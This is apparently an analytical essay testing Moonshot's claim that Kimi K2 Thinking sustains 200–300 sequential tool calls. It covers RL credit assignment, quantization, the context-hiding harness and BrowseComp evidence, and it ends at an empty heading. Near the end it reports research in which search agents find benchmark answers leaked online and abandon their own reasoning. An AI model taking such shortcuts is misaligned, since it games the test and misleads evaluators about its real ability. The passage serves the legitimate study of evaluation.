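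Kimi-Researcher's score on Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-level questions, rose from 8.6% to 26.9% during training, and Moonshot attributes almost all of that gain to reinforcement learning. The company seems to have used the same approach on the K2 family. AI Agent Index's *Kimi OK Computer*, an entry on one of Moonshot's agent products, quotes the company as saying it trained K2 into a "native Agent" through end-to-end reinforcement learning.

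Moonshot most likely made K2 Thinking by taking K2, teaching it to write out its reasoning, and giving it the kind of training Kimi-Researcher had, with harder tasks and more room to work. This is an inference. The claimed 200 to 300 calls is roughly ten times Kimi-Researcher's average number of steps, and no public source explains how Moonshot achieved that increase.

### How a reward at the end can teach persistence

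Training can make a model search longer even if it rewards only correct answers. Suppose a model makes eight runs on one difficult question, earning 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. In three runs it answers wrongly after 10 steps. In the other five it keeps searching, and two of these end with the right answer. The mean reward is 0.25, so relative to the mean each right run counts +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. The three runs that stopped at step 10 total −0.75, while the five that continued total +0.75. Training therefore makes the model more likely to continue, although most of the runs that continued failed.

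Short runs also succeed on easy questions, so training on those questions doesn't favor longer runs. A model trained on both easy and hard questions can learn to search longer only when necessary.

In *5 Thoughts on Kimi K2 Thinking*, published on Interconnects, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert writes that the ability to make hundreds of sequential tool calls "emerges naturally" in reinforcement learning when a model has to search to get the right answer. He therefore doesn't consider it a great technical feat. In his view, K2 Thinking was one of the first open models with this ability, but closed models such as OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 4 had already made it fairly standard.

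Work outside Moonshot supports the idea that the recipe is general. The developers of the search agent ASearcher also trained it end to end with reinforcement learning, using only basic search tools. *Unlocking Long-Horizon Agentic Search with Large-Scale End-to-End RL* reports that it scored 51.1 on xBench, a test of search ability. It scored 75.0, higher than Kimi-Researcher, when its developers added a summary tool and combined 16 parallel runs into a final answer.

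*Kimi K2.5* suggests that K2 Thinking's training included long runs, though it's possible that the model learned persistence on fairly short ones and simply continues when a harness allows it. The paper describes "length-overfitting", in which models trained under a strict token budget often can't make use of a larger one later and cut their reasoning short even on hard problems. If that holds for tool calls, a model that works productively for 300 steps must have had generous limits in training.

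Instructions can lengthen runs as well. When Moonshot tested K2.5 on search tasks, it told the model in the prompt that the problem was very difficult, that it must use tools, and that it should not stray from the user's question. To compare the run lengths of two models, readers need to know whether both received such a prompt. The K2 Thinking model card doesn't include the prompt Moonshot used for its search tests.

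### Which of the 300 steps earned the reward?

A single reward at the end of a run is easy to define but hard to learn from. The log-probability of a run is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so when training makes a successful run more likely under K2's objective, it pushes up the probability of every token the model wrote, all with the same weight. If five steps out of 300 decided the outcome, the other 295 get the same credit as those five.

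Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. A model might find the decisive document at step 12, spend 270 steps on dead ends, then return to the document and answer correctly. Training would then reinforce the dead ends along with the discovery. In another run, the model might do everything well until step 299 and then misread a date, and training would discourage the whole search.

Averaging over many runs helps. If a dead end is equally common in successful and failed runs, training reinforces it about as often as it discourages it, and the effects roughly cancel. But each long run takes a lot of compute, and runs with more steps require more averaging before the useful steps stand out. Kimi-Researcher's discount is a crude remedy because it gives more credit to later steps whether or not they mattered. In the example above, the discovery at step 12 would get less credit than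 any of the dead ends that followed.

A more precise remedy is to score each step, for example by training a second model to estimate, at any point in a run, how likely the run is to succeed, and rewarding the steps that raise the estimate. Moonshot trained K1.5 without such a model, and K2's objective doesn't include one either.

The K2.5 team discusses the problem for a different design, in which a main agent delegates work to sub-agents. The team chose not to train both together because of "credit assignment ambiguity" and unstable training. They point out that whether the final answer is right or wrong doesn't show which sub-agents worked well. The same is true of the steps in a single sequence. By freezing the sub-agents, the team could train the main agent on a much shorter list of decisions. K2 Thinking has no sub-agents, so it couldn't be trained this way.

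*Kimi K2.5* also changes the training objective, which matters for long runs. Moonshot uses one program to generate runs and another to train on them, and the two calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token. In K2's objective the logarithm covers the whole response, so these differences add up. If the probabilities differed by 0.01% per token, always in the same direction, the two probabilities for a whole run of 150,000 tokens would differ by a factor of about three million. Real differences go both ways and partly cancel, but the problem still gets worse with length.

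K2.5's objective therefore compares probabilities token by token and ignores the reward signal for any token whose probabilities differ too much. The team found this "essential" for stable training on long tasks with many tool calls. Moonshot released K2 Thinking between K2 and K2.5 and has not said which version of the objective it used for that model.

### How training can reward needless calls

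An outcome reward is the same whether a model finds the answer in 40 calls or 240, so it doesn't penalize useless calls, and some will remain after training. Training can even make them more common. If the model's most persistent runs are also the ones in which it repeats searches, rewarding those runs when they succeed will reinforce the repetition along with the persistence.

Some of Moonshot's documented methods could add to this. K2's rubrics listed an expected pattern of tool use, so a run could lose marks for skipping a call it did not need. Moonshot trained Kimi-Researcher on questions designed to require tools, which teach tool use well but are poorly suited to teaching a model when it doesn't need them. *How End‑to‑End Reinforcement Learning Powers the Kimi‑Researcher AI Agent*, a secondary account by Baobao Algorithm Notes, describes Kimi-Researcher running more rounds of search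 after it had a first answer, which may be sensible checking or waste.

Discounts and token budgets counteract waste, but they also penalize runs that needed to be long. The K2.5 team tried to avoid this trade-off with a method called Toggle, which alternates between two training phases. In one phase, the model can use as many tokens as the overall limit allows. In the other, a correct answer earns its reward only if it stays within a budget, which the team sets from the lengths of the model's own correct answers to that problem. The budget applies only to problems the model already solves reliably, so it doesn't penalize long work on hard ones.

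Moonshot tested Toggle on K2 Thinking itself and reported that the model's output on benchmarks shrank by 25 to 30% on average, with almost no loss in performance. Moonshot also found much less repeated verification and mechanical calculation in the model's reasoning.

This result is about reasoning tokens, and the benchmarks the team names for it, such as GPQA and MMLU-Pro, are question sets that a model can answer without tools. It doesn't establish that a quarter of K2 Thinking's tool calls are superfluous too. But training left a good deal of redundancy in the model's reasoning, and Moonshot has published nothing to show that its tool calls are less redundant.

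### Four-bit weights

The only training technique Moonshot describes in the release is quantization-aware training, which is meant to reduce the resources needed to run the model. Quantization means storing the weights with fewer bits. A four-bit integer can take only 16 values, so the software stores a scale for each group of weights and rounds each weight to one of 16 multiples of that scale. With a scale of 0.02, for example, a weight of 0.053 becomes 0.06.

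A developer can round a model's weights after training, but this introduces small errors throughout the model that the training didn't account for. According to Moonshot AI, rounding often causes substantial performance losses in thinking models because their outputs are long. Small error rates compound over tokens as they do over tool calls. For example, if rounding spoils one token in 100,000, a run of 150,000 tokens has a 78% chance of containing at least one spoiled token.

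Moonshot used quantization-aware training during K2 Thinking's post-training, but only for the expert blocks, which hold most of the parameters. This method rounds the weights whenever the model computes its output but makes adjustments to a precise copy, so training produces weights that work well after rounding.

Storing the weights in fewer bits speeds up generation because the hardware has to read the active weights from memory for each new token, which often takes longer than the arithmetic. The download sizes that Willison compared work out at about eight bits per parameter for K2 and a little over four for K2 Thinking, which is consistent with Moonshot's figure of roughly double the generation speed. Going from 50 to 100 tokens a second would cut the time needed to write 150,000 tokens from 50 minutes to 25.

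Faster generation probably also helped during training, since reinforcement learning requires the model to produce a huge number of runs. Interconnects suggests this as a likely second motive, particularly for long sequences, but Moonshot doesn't mention it.

Moonshot calls the speed-up "lossless". It ran all its published benchmarks on the four-bit model, so the scores describe the version that people can download, but it did not publish scores for a higher-precision version for comparison. Four-bit weights make each token faster to generate but do not enlarge the context window, so a long run must still fit within 256,000 tokens.

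## How can 300 steps fit into the context window?

Three hundred steps can fit only if the steps are very short or the harness removes text along the way. Moonshot's harness did remove text, so the claim of 200 to 300 calls is partly about the harness.

### The arithmetic

K2 Thinking's context window holds 256k tokens, which usually means 256 × 1,024, or 262,144. That leaves about 870 tokens per step over 300 steps, or about 1,300 over 200, for the reasoning, calls and results combined.

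Most of that space goes to tool results. *Masking Stale Observations Helps Search Agents* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that tool results made up more than 85% of the text in several search agents' records at the end of their runs. At that ratio, 870 tokens would include about 740 for results and 130, or roughly a hundred words, for reasoning and writing the call. One web page can fill several thousand tokens. The harness in *Rufus-Air* (2026), a recipe for training an open model, cuts pages off only at 95,000 tokens, so three pages of that length alone would overflow K2 Thinking's window.

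Reasoning could fill the window too. Moonshot AI's model card gives a limit of 24,000 reasoning tokens per step for the search tests, which over 300 steps would be 7.2 million tokens, or about 27 windows. A model that reached the limit at every step would fill the window during its eleventh step, so K2 Thinking must have averaged far fewer than 24,000 reasoning tokens per step in any run that reached 200 steps.

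### What Moonshot's harness hides

When tool results pushed the input past the 256k-token context window, the harness hid all previous tool outputs, according to a footnote in the model card. Moonshot calls this a "simple context management strategy". Context management refers to rules that remove or shorten earlier text.

The footnote mentions only tool outputs, so the user's question, the model's reasoning and its tool calls presumably stayed in the context window. *Kimi K2.5* describes a rule of this kind, Hide-Tool-Result, in more detail. The rule keeps the latest round of tool results and all the reasoning from earlier steps.

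If each step used 500 tokens for reasoning and calls and 3,000 for results, which are invented but plausible figures, the window would first fill at about step 75. Hiding the results would then free about 225,000 tokens, and the window would fill again at about steps 140, 195, 240 and 280. The intervals get shorter because the reasoning and calls are never removed, and by step 300 they would take up more than half the window.

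The context window also limits how much the model can reason. If its own writing averages more than about 870 tokens per step, it fills the window before step 300, even with every tool result hidden. K2 Thinking writes many times that amount on a mathematics problem.

An invented run shows what the model loses. A user asks when a certain lighthouse keeper retired. The question doesn't name the keeper, but says that a botanist named a fern after him. The window fills at step 75, and by then the record includes these entries:

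| Step | The model's writing, which stays | The tool result, which the harness hides |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Opens the lighthouse board's staff register. Notes that it lists three keepers. | Three names with dates of service, including Edvard Holm, 1889–1913 |
| 41 | Opens a botany journal. Notes that the fern is named after Holm. | The article |
| 58 | Opens a local history site. Notes that Holm retired in 1911. | A page saying that Holm fell ill in 1911 and a deputy stood in for him |

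At step 76 the model's context still contains the question, its notes and the addresses of the pages it opened. It no longer contains the date in the register, which the model didn't copy at step 12 because it hadn't yet identified Holm as the right man, or the page that would have exposed its misreading at step 58. If the model answers from its notes, it will wrongly give 1911. Reopening the register to find the correct date, 1913, takes one more call.

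The model can stay on topic and still get the answer wrong. Moonshot's phrases "coherent" and "without drift" describe keeping to the goal, which the rule makes easier because the question and the model's plan stay in context. But the model also has to write down the right facts before the harness hides them, when it isn't yet clear which ones it will need.

Old tool results often matter less than recent ones. Zhang and colleagues measured how search agents in three configurations distributed their attention at the start of each new stretch of reasoning. The models gave 54% of their attention to their own earlier reasoning and 26% to tool results, although the results were far longer. Most of the attention to results went to the latest few. When the agents reopened a page, it was usually the newest or the very first.

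Moonshot didn't publish how often its rule was triggered. If most runs ended within 50 steps, it may have affected only a few. But a run of 200 to 300 calls would have triggered it unless the results were unusually short, so the rule probably affected most of the runs that the claim is about.

### How much does context management add?

Moonshot has not published a score for K2 Thinking with the rule switched off, but it did publish a comparison for the next model, K2.5. On BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard web searches, K2.5 scored 60.6% without context management and 74.9% with it. In the test without it, Moonshot counted every run that exceeded the context window as a failure.

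That 14-point gain came from a different rule, though, called "discard-all". When the history reaches a set length, the harness deletes all of it and the model starts again from the question. Moonshot took this rule from *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), and kept Hide-Tool-Result for K2.5's runs on Humanity's Last Exam.

Discard-all effectively gives the model several separate attempts. If each attempt has a 30% chance of reaching an answer before the next reset, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is about 83%. A 300-step run might be five 60-step searches, with nothing carried over from one to the next. Calling that a sequence of 300 calls would be misleading. K2 Thinking's rule is better in this respect because it keeps the reasoning.

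K2.5 got its highest score, 78.4%, when a main agent divided the work among parallel sub-agents. *Kimi K2.5* presents this as another form of context management, since each sub-agent has its own window and returns only what the main agent needs. The paper adds that rules such as Hide-Tool-Result and discard-all "often sacrifice structural information or intermediate reasoning". However, Moonshot trained K2.5 to delegate, so this gain doesn't come from the harness alone.

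In the same table, context management raises DeepSeek-V3.2 from 51.4% to 67.6% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 from 37.0% to 57.8%. K2.5 beats DeepSeek-V3.2 by nine points when neither model uses context management, but loses by seven when only DeepSeek-V3.2 does.

*AgentSwing* (Feng, Su and colleagues, 2026) compares several rules under the same conditions, using three open models on 200 BrowseComp questions. Each model had a window of 128,000 tokens and, when it used context management, at most 400 turns. The rules took effect when the record reached 20% or 40% of the window, depending on the model. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly.

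| Rule | GPT-OSS-120B | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Tongyi DeepResearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.5 | 43.5 | 48.0 |
| Discard all | 50.5 | 58.0 | 58.0 |
| Keep the last five turns | 52.5 | 52.0 | 53.0 |
| Summarize | 48.0 | 48.5 | 55.0 |
| Choose among the three | 60.0 | 62.5 | 60.5 |

In the last row, the harness tries all three rules whenever the record gets too long, lets each copy of the run continue for a few turns, and prompts the model to choose which copy to keep. With only 200 questions, differences of a few points may be due to chance, but every rule helped every model.

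In one run, DeepSeek-V3.2 tried to identify a rapper. By turn 23 it had collected several wrong candidates and one new clue. Discarding everything sent it back to a broad search, and summarizing carried forward the wrong candidate the model favoured. Keeping the last turns preserved the clue, which led to the answer. In another run, discarding everything worked better.

The timing of summaries also matters. *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (Li, Zhang et al., 2026) tested three other models on 150 BrowseComp questions. When the harness wrote a summary every time the record reached 30% of the window, scores rose by five to nine points. When it regularly asked the model whether to summarize now, with a short list of criteria such as having just settled a sub-question, scores rose by 11 to 15 points. The runs also cost less than those without summaries. In one example, a badly timed summary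 removed facts the model had already verified, and the model guessed.

The gain depends on the task. On Humanity's Last Exam, the three fixed rules in Feng and colleagues' study never added more than about three points. In *LoHoSearch* (2026), a test with harder searches than BrowseComp, the best combination of discard-all and a checking step added 6.8 points, compared with 14.0 on BrowseComp.

These results don't give a figure for K2 Thinking, partly because its rule removed less than discard-all and took effect later. Its window was also twice as large as the one in *AgentSwing*, and *When the harness decides success* (2026) cites a study of coding agents in which context management mattered more as windows shrank. My best reading is that the rule added between 0 and 15 points on BrowseComp, a range too wide to be much use.

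### More calls, but not always more answers

Context management also changes how many calls a model makes. *DeepSeek-V3.2* reports that summarizing the record raised the average run on BrowseComp to 364 steps. Another model therefore averaged more than 300 steps, with help from its harness, a month after K2 Thinking's release. Summarizing scored up to 60.2%, while discard-all reached 67.6%.

*Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contains the closest controlled test of Moonshot's rule. One of the rules it tests removes every tool result except the latest when the record reaches a set length. On 100 BrowseComp questions, this raised the score of Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B from 35.0% to 44.6% and its average number of tool calls from 22 to 41. For GLM-4.7, from the Chinese company Zhipu, the score rose from 33.8% to 46.0% and the average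 number of calls from 28 to 46.

In this test the extra calls came with more right answers, but the models hadn't been running out of space. Without the rule, both models gave up or offered an uncertain wrong answer in more than half of their runs, long before the window was full. They did so more often as failed attempts piled up in the record. Removing old results, which Xia and colleagues did at just 32,000 tokens, helped, while telling the models to continue searching made almost no difference.

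Moonshot's rule took effect only at 256k tokens, so it couldn't have helped in this way early in a run. If K2 Thinking regularly searched until its window was full, its training had already made it more persistent than these models.

Zhang and colleagues found that extra calls can also be wasted. Their rule hid every tool result older than the last five turns but kept the reasoning and the calls. They tested it with models of 4 to 284 billion parameters and several search engines, mostly on BrowseComp-Plus, a version of BrowseComp that uses a fixed collection of documents instead of the live web. The largest gain was 11.7 points, for a mid-sized model with a good search engine. With weak search engines, the gain was three to seven points, because they often failed to find the evidence.

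For the strongest combinations, the gain mostly disappeared. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B made 69 more calls per question with the rule than without it, but its accuracy only rose from 79.4% to 79.5%. The rule introduced about as many wrong answers as it corrected. On questions where the rule did harm, the model used many more tokens and turns because it had to search again for pages it had already read.

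*AgentSwing* reports a similar result for Tongyi DeepResearch, a search model from Alibaba. On the 45 questions where all three fixed rules took effect, the model got nine right under each rule. The average run took 153 turns when the harness kept the last five turns, 216 with summaries and 341 with discard-all. A developer using discard-all could therefore have advertised more than 300 turns, although the model solved no more of these questions than it did by keeping the last five, which took fewer than half as many turns.

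### Model or harness?

Context management can reasonably be treated as an ordinary part of an agent, because no model can work through hundreds of web pages without some way of clearing space. Moonshot's rule adds no information about the answer, so K2 Thinking still has to choose every search and write notes that it can use after the sources are cleared.

A harness also can't make up for a weak model. Xia and colleagues found that letting a main agent delegate parts of the search to sub-agents was the best of seven methods for Qwen3.5-397B but among the worst for GLM-4.7. The size of the window may also matter less than how well it is managed. The search agent in *LongSeeker* (2026) manages its own record, and its context levelled off at about 15,000 tokens over long runs.

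Models can also be trained to manage their own context instead of leaving it to the harness. In *Trained Agentic Context Management*, Sandlund (2026) gave models one tool for reading part of a document and another for starting a fresh copy of themselves on a subtask. Models that hadn't been trained with these tools used them badly. Kimi K2.6, for example, started copies only occasionally, and models sometimes passed the entire question to a copy unchanged.

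Sandlund then trained a small Qwen model on examples of splitting up the work, with a limit of 8,000 tokens per copy. It was tested on questions that require counting and comparing items across a long document, against OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which read the document whole. The Qwen model scored about the same as GPT-5.4 at 80,000 tokens (56% against 54%) and 320,000 tokens (47% against 48%), but was behind at 160,000 (46% against 56%). These figures are rough because there were only 30 questions per length, and reading a document is a different task from searching the web. But they suggest that a model can learn to manage its own context.

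Moonshot may have trained K2 Thinking with its hiding rule switched on, as it had trained Kimi-Researcher with a mechanism for discarding documents. That would have given the model a reason to learn to take good notes. *LexiHorizon* (2026) limited how much tool output a search model could see during both training and testing, and links the limit to more sustained tool use. Moonshot hasn't said whether it also limited the tool output K2 Thinking could see during training.

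The same weights give very different results in different harnesses, which is a reason not to credit the model alone. In *Rufus-Air*, turning off context management lowered the model's BrowseComp score by 10.7 points, more than any other single choice varied at that stage. The paper classes discard-all as extra computation at inference time and avoids it when measuring what the model has learned from training.

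The sample harness in K2 Thinking's model card never removes a tool result. With the invented figures above, a developer who copied that code for a web search would fill the context window at about step 75. The rule for removing old results takes only a few lines to add, but it appears in a footnote about benchmarks, not in the instructions for using the model.

The 200 to 300 calls are therefore best credited to both K2 Thinking and a harness that hides old tool results. To find out how much each contributed, Moonshot could run the same questions with and without hiding, and report how often the harness hid results and how many of those runs ended in a right answer. Three months later, it published scores with and without hiding for K2.5.

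## How far does the BrowseComp score support the claim?

K2 Thinking scored 60.2% on BrowseComp, OpenAI's benchmark of hard web searches, in a harness that allowed up to 300 steps per question. The score is good evidence that the model searches well, but much weaker evidence that it does useful work after step 200, because a model that found nearly all its answers within 80 steps could have scored the same. Tests of other models suggest that most correct answers come early.

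### The benchmark

OpenAI released BrowseComp in April 2025. Human trainers wrote its 1,266 questions on subjects including entertainment, science, history, politics and geography. According to *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025), the trainers aimed for questions that are hard to solve but have short, easily verified answers. OpenAI also checked that neither ChatGPT, with or without browsing, nor an early version of its search agent Deep Research could solve them.

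The trainers wrote the questions backwards, starting with the answer. For a little-known college, for example, a trainer could collect true details that each fit many places but together fit only one. In one BrowseComp question, which *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) quotes in part, the clues to a "learning institution" include a three-day event in 2002 and a graduation ceremony in 2003. Anyone who already has the right name can check those dates in minutes, but a searcher without it may have to go through one school after another.

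A model that keeps searching is more likely to answer questions like this. If 100 schools fit the easier clues and each takes two calls to check, the model could need 200 calls. But if it correctly guesses the school from what it learned in training, it needs only a call or two to confirm the answer.

A second language model grades each answer by comparing it with the reference answer. A correct answer at step 4 counts the same as one at step 290.

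Moonshot compares its result with a "human baseline of 29.2%", but doesn't say how long the people had or whether anyone checked their answers. *LiveBrowseComp* reports a similar test, in which annotators solved 30% of the BrowseComp questions. They could use only web search and had to spend at least two hours on a question before giving up. So the human figure is best understood as what people find in a few hours of searching. At one search or page per minute, a person would make 120 "calls" in two hours and still fail on most of these questions.

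### Moonshot's result and the comparisons

Moonshot AI gave K2 Thinking a search tool, a web browser and a code interpreter. The harness allowed 300 steps, with up to 24,000 reasoning tokens in each, and hid old tool outputs when the context window overflowed. OpenAI's o3-mini was the judge. The model card lists these scores:

| Model | BrowseComp score | Origin of the score |
|---|---|---|
| K2 Thinking | 60.2% | Moonshot's own test |
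| GPT-5 (high effort) | 54.9% | Published results |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 40.1% | Published results |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (thinking) | 24.1% | Published results |
| K2 0905 | 7.4% | Not stated |

Moonshot put an asterisk on every rival score that it measured itself, under the same conditions as K2 Thinking. None of the three rivals' BrowseComp scores has an asterisk, so they come from tests that may have used different tools, prompts and step limits.

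Differences between harnesses can affect scores by more than K2 Thinking's lead. In *W&D*, Lin, Liew and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5 on the full benchmark in a harness that made the model issue several tool calls per step. Without any context management, it scored 62.2% at medium effort, 7.3 points more than OpenAI had reported for the same model at high effort and two points more than K2 Thinking. *Jais 3* (2026), a paper on an Arabic-language model, describes its BrowseComp scores as "not strictly comparable" because the harness differs between models.

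Chance is a smaller concern. Moonshot lists three search benchmarks as averages over four runs, and BrowseComp isn't one of them, so 60.2% probably comes from a single attempt at each question. That would be 762 right answers out of 1,266. The standard error is

√(0.602 × 0.398 / 1,266) ≈ 0.014

or 1.4 percentage points, which gives a 95% range of about 57.5% to 62.9%. The gap to GPT-5 is 5.3 points, or about 2.7 standard errors of the difference, if the two results are treated as independent samples. Luck alone is an unlikely explanation for a gap of that size, but a different harness is a perfectly good one.

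Outsiders have had trouble reproducing the score. On the forum page for Moonshot AI's K2.5, one user reported about 45% for K2 Thinking without context management, and about 53% with a harness that kept only the most recent tool results. The user copied the tool format from a sample run Moonshot had released, and said the same approach reproduced the scores of four other developers' models.

Someone replying on Moonshot's behalf said the numbers were far below the normal range and suspected a large mismatch in the set-up. They recommended using Moonshot's system prompt and cutting each search result to about 2,000 tokens. The user didn't share any code, so it isn't clear what went wrong.

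### The same score from two kinds of run

Moonshot's launch post leads with three benchmarks, and only BrowseComp has a stated limit high enough to allow a run of 200 to 300 steps. Humanity's Last Exam was limited to 120 steps, and Moonshot gives no limit for SWE-bench Verified, a programming test.

The step limit only permits long runs. Moonshot did not publish the distribution of run lengths on BrowseComp or the solve rate by step. The following table describes two hypothetical models, A and B, that each answer 762 of the 1,266 questions correctly.

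| Run ended at step | Runs of A | Right | Runs of B | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–80 | 850 | 735 | 420 | 360 |
| 81–200 | 130 | 22 | 330 | 222 |
| 201–300 | 286 | 5 | 516 | 180 |
| Total | 1,266 | 762 | 1,266 | 762 |

Models A and B both score 60.2%. Suppose the harness had stopped every run at step 80 and counted the unfinished ones as failures. A would still have scored 58.1%, ahead of GPT-5's published result, but B would have scored 28.4%. The last 100 steps add 0.4 points to A's score and 14.2 points to B's.

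Moonshot could have made the same claim about either model. A passes step 200 on 286 questions, so it "can execute" that many steps in a row, but it answers only five of those questions correctly. Only B fits the claim as most readers will understand it.

The score also doesn't show how many runs reached the limit before giving an answer. Feng and colleagues split a score into two factors: the share of runs that end with an answer before the turns or the context run out, and the share of those answers that are right. K2 Thinking could have scored 60.2% by answering every question and being right on 60.2% of them, or by answering 70% and being right on 86% of those. A higher limit could have raised the score only in the second case.

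The test software can also affect how many runs end with an answer. In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), it prompts the model to answer shortly before its turns run out. Moonshot doesn't say whether K2 Thinking received such a prompt near step 300, or how many runs reached that point.

### What changed between 7.4% and 60.2%?

K2 Thinking got about 670 more questions right than K2 0905, a model with the same architecture. We can't tell from this comparison whether longer runs caused the increase, because at least two other things changed. K2 Thinking writes out its reasoning, and it had further training on tool use. The budget may have changed too, since Moonshot doesn't give the step limit or the prompt behind K2 0905's 7.4%.

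Reasoning at length before acting is not enough by itself for a high BrowseComp score. Lin and colleagues also tested Qwen3-235B-Thinking, an open model from Alibaba that reasons this way, on the first 100 BrowseComp questions. It got only eight right, in an average of 18.5 steps. When the harness made it issue three calls per step, its runs grew to an average of 52.1 steps and it got 11 right, so the extra steps did little to make up for its poor searching.

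K2 0905's score of 7.4% also fits poorly with Moonshot's explanation that earlier models degrade after 30 to 50 steps. When Lin and colleagues forced GPT-5, which made one call per step, to answer early, it got 44 of the 100 questions right at step 10 and 55 at step 25. A model that searched as well as GPT-5 for 30 steps and then degraded should score around 50%. K2 0905 must have been failing much earlier, perhaps by searching poorly from the start or by settling for the first plausible answer. The rise to 60.2% could then come mostly from better performance in the first 50 steps.

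Moonshot could have separated these explanations by running K2 0905 in K2 Thinking's harness, K2 Thinking with a 40-step limit, and K2 Thinking with its written reasoning kept as short as possible.

### How accuracy grows with more steps

Lin and colleagues' experiment provides the closest published equivalent to the curve that Moonshot left out. They gave GPT-5 the same 100 questions under different limits, with one call per step, and made it answer when it reached the limit.

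| Step limit | Right answers out of 100 | Average steps used |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 44 | 9.7 |
| 25 | 55 | 20.3 |
| 50 | 60 | 31.9 |
| 100 | 66 | 45.7 |
| 150 | 70 | 49.8 |
| 300 | 67 | 54.7 |

With 100 questions, the standard error is almost five points, so the last three scores are effectively the same. GPT-5's curve rises steeply until about step 25, more slowly until about step 100, then flattens.

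GPT-5 used an average of 54.7 steps when it had a limit of 300, the same limit as K2 Thinking. At that average, at most 27% of its runs can have reached step 200, and the real share must be lower because the other runs also took steps. Raising the limit from 100 to 300 lengthened the average run by only nine steps.

The experiment also casts doubt on how far BrowseComp tests *sequential* calls. When GPT-5 made three or four calls per step, it got 68 questions right in an average of 16 steps, or roughly 45 to 60 calls. With one call per step, it got 66 right in an average of 45.7 steps. Making several calls at once cut the number of steps by about two-thirds while the number of calls stayed about the same, so many searches on BrowseComp evidently don't depend on the result of the previous one.

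Other models' right answers also tend to come from shorter runs. *OpenResearcher* (2026) analyses more than 97,000 synthetic research runs, in which successful runs averaged 38.4 tool calls and failed ones 71.7, with extra searches making up most of the difference. *Scaling Agents via Continual Pre-training* (2025) pools BrowseComp with three other benchmarks and reports that a search agent was right in only 17.5% of runs that went beyond 40 tool-call turns. Hard questions cause long runs, so these figures don't prove that the extra calls were useless, but they do mean that long runs contribute few of the right answers.

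No other team appears to have published run lengths for K2 Thinking on BrowseComp. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest substitute. It tests six open models, including K2 Thinking's successor K2.6, on BrowseComp-Plus, a version of the benchmark with 830 questions and a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents. Annotators have marked the documents that contain enough information to answer each question, so the researchers could tell when a model had found enough information to answer.

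K2.6 got 69.2% right with a median of 22 searches per question and a mean of 27. It issued about one search per turn, so these were mostly sequential. Liu and colleagues then estimated how many right answers each model would keep if it had to stop after a set number of searches. They assumed that a model which had already found a decisive document would give the same answer. At 20 searches, the six models would keep between 86% and 92% of their right answers, and at 40, between 97% and 99.8%. The true figures may be somewhat lower, since a model forced to stop might not recognize what it had found.

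Across the six models, accuracy rose with the amount of relevant evidence a model found, not with the amount of searching it did. In successful runs, the models found the evidence early and stopped soon afterwards, while in failed runs they continued for much longer without finding the rest. K2.6 did not need more searching in just over half of its failures, because it had already retrieved a document sufficient to answer the question.

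This study can't rule out useful work after step 200, because its harness capped every run at 128 turns, and 16.5% of K2.6's runs ended without an answer. A good search engine over a small collection also finds documents faster than a live web search. Still, the median was 22 searches, far fewer than 200.

Chen et al. (2026), who created BrowseComp-Plus, are more favourable to long searches, finding that stronger agents do better by making more search calls. Both findings can hold if extra searches help a model that would otherwise stop after three or four but matter much less among models that all make dozens. GPT-5's curve also fits this pattern.

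The best evidence that late steps can be useful comes from Feng and colleagues. On 122 of their 200 BrowseComp questions, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B exceeded its context limit under every rule they tested. Under the rule that deletes the whole history, it averaged 297 turns on these hard questions and answered 35 of them correctly.

But that average is misleading because only 51 of the 122 runs ended with an answer. If the other 71 used all 400 turns, the 51 that finished averaged about 154 turns. So another model, with help from its harness, found a good number of answers well after step 100, though perhaps not many after step 200.

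K2 Thinking probably falls between A and B, closer to A. Its training may have made it more persistent than GPT-5 or K2.6, and Moonshot's choice of a 300-step limit suggests at least some of its runs were long. But the last 100 steps could account for much of the 60.2% only if they were far more productive than they were in any of these tests.

### Answers from memory and from leaks

Some of the right answers may have required little searching. The *LiveBrowseComp* researchers gave models four attempts at each BrowseComp question without any tools. MiniMax's M2.5 answered 44.5% of the questions correctly at least once, K2.6 answered 25.5%, and K2.5, which is closer to K2 Thinking, answered 19.7%. When models could search, an unusually large group of BrowseComp runs ended within a few turns. The researchers' explanation is that the models already suspected the answer and used a search or two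 to confirm it.

The models then searched a collection from which every document supporting the right answer had been removed. K2.6's score fell to 2.3%, far below what it had managed from memory alone. The unhelpful results led it away from answers it could have given at the start, so a long run can make an answer worse.

The researchers also traced the source of the models' search queries when the supporting documents were available. More than half of the queries contained key information that first appeared in the model's own reasoning rather than in anything it had retrieved, and the share exceeded 60% in later rounds. When K2.5 retrieved a document that supported the answer, it used that evidence within the next three rounds only 31.5% of the time. So at least in K2.5, the results often didn't shape the next action, even with interleaved thinking.

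To test searching without help from memory, the team wrote 335 new questions that depend on obscure facts from the previous 90 days. People solved 31% of them, which makes them about as hard for people as BrowseComp. Without tools, no model answered more than 2%. With tools, K2.6 scored 31.7%, compared with 62.4% on BrowseComp in the same harness, and K2.5's score also halved. The team did not test K2 Thinking, but at least some of its 60.2% BrowseComp score very likely came from memory.

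A search agent can also take a shortcut by finding leaked answers, since people post benchmark questions and answers on the web. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied six medical question sets and found that leaks raised scores by up to 4%. For one of the older sets, the agent could find the answers to nearly a quarter of the questions online. When it found a leaked answer, it usually abandoned its own reasoning and used that answer.

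Nobody has published a comparable estimate for K2 Thinking on BrowseComp. Moonshot blocked access to Hugging Face, a site that hosts many benchmark datasets, but Wang and colleagues found that leaks also come from forums, question banks and educational websites. The effect was probably small when K2 Thinking came out in November 2025, because BrowseComp was only seven months old and the older benchmarks leaked the most in the medical tests. Any leaked answers the model found would have shortened those runs, which makes the score a slightly worse guide to long searches.

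### Scores in late 2026

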